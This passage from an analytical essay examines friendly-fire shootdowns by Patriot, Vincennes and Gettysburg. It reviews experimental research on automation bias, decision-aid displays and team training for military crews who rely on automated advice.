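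Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Later, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track. A tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. One battery fired at once. There was no missile for the interceptor's seeker to detect, and it picked up the F-18 instead.

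An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the Army had trained crews to trust the system and drilled them in set procedures more than in judgement. He had warned about such problems in 1992, which makes it harder to treat the shootdowns as bad luck. Afterwards, Patriot units needed Air Force permission for every shot. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for units to ask first.

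### Which faults would more automation remove?

The two naval shootdowns combined four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Vincennes | Gettysburg | Likely effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | IFF console still reading replies from the airfield | Unreliable IFF and Link 16 | Better if software detects the fault, worse if it acts on it |
| Display | No altitude on the large screens | IFF fault not apparent to the new watch | Better |
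| Teamwork | Nobody checked the reported dive, and Sides did not speak up | Little practice together, missed calls to cease fire | Small improvement at most |
| Judgement | Pressing the fight with the gunboats | Firing with a poor grasp of the situation | Depends on the rules that people set |

Automation would have helped Vincennes most by reporting the aircraft's altitude. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF console follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" beside a track. Such changes spare people from comparing numbers in a crisis but leave the decision to them.

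Automatic fire would have spared the airliner under some rules but not others. A system set to engage only sea-skimming missiles would not have fired at an aircraft above 12,000 feet. But a system set to engage any "assumed enemy" that came within 20 nautical miles without answering would have fired about a minute and a half earlier than Rogers did. His hesitation gave the crew more time to discover the mistake, although they did not use it.

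On Gettysburg, an automatic system acting on the same false identification would also have destroyed the first jet, and it might have fired at the third. A speed check could have helped if the jets had already slowed to land, since an anti-ship cruise missile flies much faster than a landing aircraft. The public accounts do not give the jets' speeds.

A more dependable improvement would be software that tests the IFF system against aircraft the ship has already identified by other means. Suppose it checks ten of them and raises an alarm if three or more fail to reply. With a normal failure rate of 2%, fewer than one check in a thousand would raise a false alarm. With a failure rate of 30%, a single check would detect the problem 62% of the time, and repeated checks would detect it more often. After an alarm, the software could mark every missing reply as unreliable and suspend any automatic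 rule that depended on IFF. Suspending a rule would weaken the defence against real missiles, so the captain would need to be able to restore it.

Software helps less when people do not speak up. A data link could have carried the Sides operators' identification to Vincennes, but only if they had entered it. Carlson kept his doubts to himself partly because he assumed that the more advanced ship had the better picture, so more automation could even discourage challenges. Exercises in which a junior operator or a less capable ship has the right answer would let crews practice challenging a cruiser that is about to fire.

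## What experiments show about reliance on automated advice

Gettysburg's crew relied on an identification system that was failing. But a crew can also lose its ship by doubting a system that works, so teaching officers to be more sceptical of their equipment would only replace one risk with another. Researchers have used simulators to study how well people tell good information from bad and what helps them do it.

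### Four outcomes of reliance

An officer's reliance on a machine's advice is appropriate to the extent that the officer accepts the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. The officer can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice.

The share of advice an officer accepts reveals little about this. Suppose that software labels 100 tracks as hostile or friendly and gets 80 right. Three officers each accept 80 of the labels:

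| Officer | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts labels at random | 64 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Misses every error | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The software alone would make 80 correct decisions, so only the officer who catches its errors does better. Asking the three officers how much they trust the software might not distinguish them either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes trust in technology as an attitude that depends on emotion, personality and past experience as well as reason.

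Some military writers nevertheless treat more trust as the goal. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) opens with a fictional attack in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer because its captain has set Aegis to wait for a person's permission. More trust would help in that story, but it would make things worse on a ship whose system had mistaken a friendly jet for a missile, and the captain may not know which situation the ship is in.

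Two of the outcomes also affect the earlier comparison between automatic fire and human approval, in which *r* was the share of wrong shots that the officer would prevent. That calculation assumed that the officer never refuses to fire at a real missile. If the officer refuses to fire at 5% of real missiles and each of those hits the ship, automatic fire is better when the probability that a track is hostile exceeds 80%, rather than 83%. If the officer also stops only half of the wrong shots, the threshold falls to 67%.

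Automation bias lowers *r*, and it can also lead an officer to overlook a danger because the software raised no alarm. The table leaves out that mistake because it counts only advice the software gave, but on a quiet watch the software gives no advice most of the time.

### What crews got wrong in the simulator

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress research programme, which ran through most of the 1990s. It mainly studied how CIC teams handle information, not how they respond to a machine's recommendations. It is still relevant to reliance because an officer can reject wrong advice only by comparing it with other information.

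Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the first ten teams, which worked through Persian Gulf scenarios in a simulated Aegis CIC. Aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship, ignored its warnings and eventually flew away, as usually happens in real encounters.

Observers recorded nearly 150 errors, or about five per scenario. The most common was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times. More than half of those cases came from a single scenario, so the total may reflect that scenario as much as the crews. Teams failed 21 times to act on a report from one of their own members and 6 times to verify a reported track. Inexperience with the simulator also caused some mistakes.

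One team repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when it meant a hostile one, including in orders. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers in later tests made similar memory errors, such as remembering track 7003 as 7033 or a climbing aircraft as a descending one. Some kept their first assessment of a contact throughout the scenario, whatever they learned afterwards. These crews were experienced and were not under real attack.

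Few teams acted to get more information. Only one of the ten turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would turn too, which would be strong evidence about where the aircraft was going. Hutchins and Kowalski did not count this as an error by the other nine, because no rule required the turn.

### New displays after Vincennes

The programme's designers deliberately left the decisions to people. Their displays filtered the data very little and mostly replaced numbers with pictures. One plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed the track's history each time an officer selected it. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might mean assuming it carried a weapon, which a friendly pilot could fly over and check. A refined version had an arrow showing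 whether a track was climbing or descending.

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new ones added, so the researchers could compare each team with itself.

| Measure | With the new displays |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
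| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings, and aiming fire-control radar at contacts | No clear difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Questions about which track an order meant | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

The test was small, but the result is useful because recognising a dangerous contact earlier leaves more time for everything that follows. The extra questions about orders may also be a good sign. The researchers noticed that officers named tracks more precisely when they had the displays, which probably encouraged others to query a vague order.

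The test provided weaker evidence on attacks against friendly or neutral aircraft, the problem that had prompted the programme. Officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid such attacks, but the published results do not give a rate of wrongful attacks. The performance measures covered threats recognised, actions taken and words exchanged. A crew that acts sooner against real threats might also act sooner against an airliner.

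The researchers also lacked the resources to test each display separately. They dropped one that compared a track with a template for known threats, because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. That display came closest to giving automated advice about what a track was.

### Training the team

The programme also tried to change how team members help one another. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed an experiment with 12 teams at two Navy schools. Some teams learned to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to pass on information before being asked. Others had the same training, and their tactical action officer also gave them regular summaries of the situation. A control group received neither the training nor the summaries.

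Trained teams improved on both performance and teamwork, while the control teams stayed about the same or did slightly worse. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those among the three groups about 1% of the time. But that figure treats each team's two final scenarios as independent, and a strong team will tend to do well in both, so the result is less certain than it looks. Different observers scored the teams at the two schools, and their scores followed different patterns.

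Disagreement among observers may also have made those scores unreliable. Johnston, Paris and Smith acknowledged in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999) that getting observers to agree on the performance index had been a major challenge, and Green had used an earlier form of that index.

*Guided team self-correction* (2008) later provided better evidence from two studies of US Navy command and control teams, one with 25 teams and the other with 13. After an exercise, some teams discussed their teamwork under set headings with an instructor's guidance. The rest had the usual debrief, which went through events in order and gave them less chance to take part. The guided teams developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork in the larger study, and worked together better and achieved more in the smaller one. A guided debrief might have given Gettysburg's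 strike group a chance to find out what was not working, but only if the group had trained together first.

The programme's full training would have taken about 12.5 hours. Johnston and colleagues cut it to about five and a half hours, plus a 45-minute lesson for the two officers who would use the new displays. That is not much for a ship preparing to deploy, but new crew members join all the time and would need the training too.

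### When "unknown" may mean a friend

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a problem much like Gettysburg's. Their 24 participants used a simulated aid for soldiers that queries a target's transponder. The aid returns "unknown" for any target without a working transponder, whether hostile, neutral or friendly. Its reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers told only half of the participants how reliable it was.

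Suppose that "unknown" means a hostile target 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. The soldier then notices something three times as likely with a friendly target as with a hostile one. The odds fall to 4 to 3, so the target is still probably hostile. If "unknown" had meant hostile only 67% of the time, or odds of 2 to 1, the same observation would bring the odds to 2 to 3, and the target would probably be friendly. A soldier therefore needs to know how reliable the aid is to judge how much to rely on it and how much the observation should count.

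Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to call a target hostile more appropriately than those who did not. This is good evidence for telling a ship's watch when IFF is failing, but it does not show that the information is enough. Participants' reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in its answers, but not with how reliable they believed it to be.

How the aid shows its reliability also matters. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian defence research programme on such aids, reports an experiment in which the displayed picture visibly degraded as the aid became less reliable. People became better at telling targets apart. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was part of the main display than when it appeared separately. On a warship, this suggests fading or breaking the symbol for a doubtful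 identity rather than putting a fault message on another screen, where the next watch may not read it.

### Returning to manual work on a submarine

Automation can also reduce the knowledge an officer needs to catch its mistakes. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and colleagues have studied this in simulated submarine track management, where a person tracks surrounding vessels and reports their activity.

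*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with automation that collected and analysed information but made no decisions. When it ran continuously, people performed better and felt less busy, but they knew less about the situation and did worse on a related task they still had to do by hand. Letting people switch the automation on and off brought smaller benefits and still reduced their awareness. Automation that switched itself on under heavy load brought no benefit.

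*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) compared automation that presented information with automation that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either stopped unexpectedly or began to give wrong advice. Recommendations improved performance more than information alone did, and the student participants coped with both kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues had also found no significant difficulty in returning to manual work.

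These results are more encouraging than the usual warning that automation leaves people helpless when it fails. But the participants had used the automation only briefly, so their manual skills had no time to fade, whereas a sailor may depend on the same software for months. The loss of awareness is more worrying for a warship. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, also found it in a ship simulator, where using an autopilot and having a high workload each reduced what the helmsman knew about the surroundings, and the two effects added up. An attack would raise the crew's workload when automation had already reduced its awareness.

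### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants received advice described as coming from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

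If the same is true of sailors, a short introduction to a new decision aid could make them rely on it too much. This worry is reasonable, but the effect is not established. Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice people received, but they could not assign how much people already knew about AI, and people who study AI may also differ in other ways. The experiment was also a survey, so wrong answers put no pilots in danger.

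*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits the earlier argument that an approving officer is most useful when he or she has information that the software lacks.

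### Showing confidence and giving reasons

One proposed remedy is for software to display a confidence level with each recommendation. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection task and an imperfect aid, presented as an expert or a novice with a confidence level of 75%, 50% or 25%. People were more willing to follow the expert aid when its confidence level was high. The number evidently influenced them, which is helpful only if it is accurate. The University of Plymouth's cross-checks still gave high scores to false contacts that appeared together, and showing an officer such a score could make the deception more convincing.

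A single reliability figure also does not show which type of mistake the software makes. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which both error type and reliability affected people's use of forecasting software. In a CIC, software that sometimes misses missiles could have the same reliability as software that sometimes mistakes airliners for missiles, but an officer should check the first when it is silent and the second when it raises an alarm.

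Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explaining an AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. For example, "fast, low and closing" is a plausible reason to identify an aircraft radar contact as a missile, but it also describes a jet returning to its carrier.

Unlike this kind of explanation, the post-Vincennes list of evidence included evidence against the assessment and showed what was missing. That seems the better design for an officer who has to catch errors. Morrison and colleagues found that the list was most helpful when the data conflicted and the officer had time to read it. Officers found displays that were mostly text harder to use. They preferred the pictures for quick decisions, and few would read a list with a sea-skimming missile 49 seconds away.

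### Deciding before seeing the advice

Officers could also make their own judgement before the software shows its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people still accepted some of it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a navy that chooses displays by asking sailors what they like may pick less effective ones.

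Deciding first takes time, and in the earlier salvo example the defenders lost both destroyers because each approval took four seconds longer. This remedy therefore suits slower contacts, such as boats and distant aircraft, and situations where an uncrewed picket provides extra minutes. A captain approving an engagement rule in harbour could also use it, by predicting which recorded tracks the rule would fire at before seeing the software's answer.

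### Training with failures

People may check automated advice more carefully after seeing a system fail than after only being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but still did not check everything they should have.

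Teams also benefit from disruption during training. *Training adaptive teams* describes an experiment in which 26 teams flew nine missions with a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Some teams had learned a standard procedure, some had learned one another's jobs, and some had trained while the researchers disrupted how they normally worked together. The teams that had trained with disruption did significantly better on tests with unfamiliar situations.

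Exposing crews to automation failures in training is the most promising of the remedies for a ship under missile attack, because it takes time before the fight rather than during it. It could add to their workload later, since a sailor who has learned to check more will have less time for other tasks. Trainers also have to vary the failures. A crew that has seen IFF fail only by going silent may not be ready for an IFF system that attaches an old reply to the wrong track.

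### Errors at the worst moment

In most of these experiments, the researchers scheduled the mistakes in the advice, whereas an enemy would try to cause them all at once. Suppose an aid is wrong about 20 of the 1,000 tracks it assesses during a deployment, which makes it 98% reliable. If an enemy causes 8 of those errors among the 10 tracks of a single attack, the aid is only 20% reliable when the crew most needs it. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier reviews that found an aid starts to do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70%. That figure averages very different tasks, but 20% is far below it.

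If an enemy has made the aid less reliable, telling the crew its average reliability would make matters worse. An officer who knows that the aid is 98% reliable has good reason to follow it, and its advice will have been right for months. Showing reliability protects against an enemy only if the software can detect that conditions have changed, for example when aircraft the ship has already identified stop answering IFF.

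The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Students and members of the public make large experiments affordable, but they may not rely on machines as a trained watch does. The Navy's own studies used small numbers of experienced people, in sessions that lasted hours or a day or two. A real watch may go weeks without an attack, which gives people far more opportunity to stop checking the machine's advice.

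No experiment can ethically make participants believe they are about to die. Green found no clear difference in performance between high-stress and low-stress scenarios, but the high-stress ones only gave teams more to do, without the danger that the crew of the Vincennes faced.
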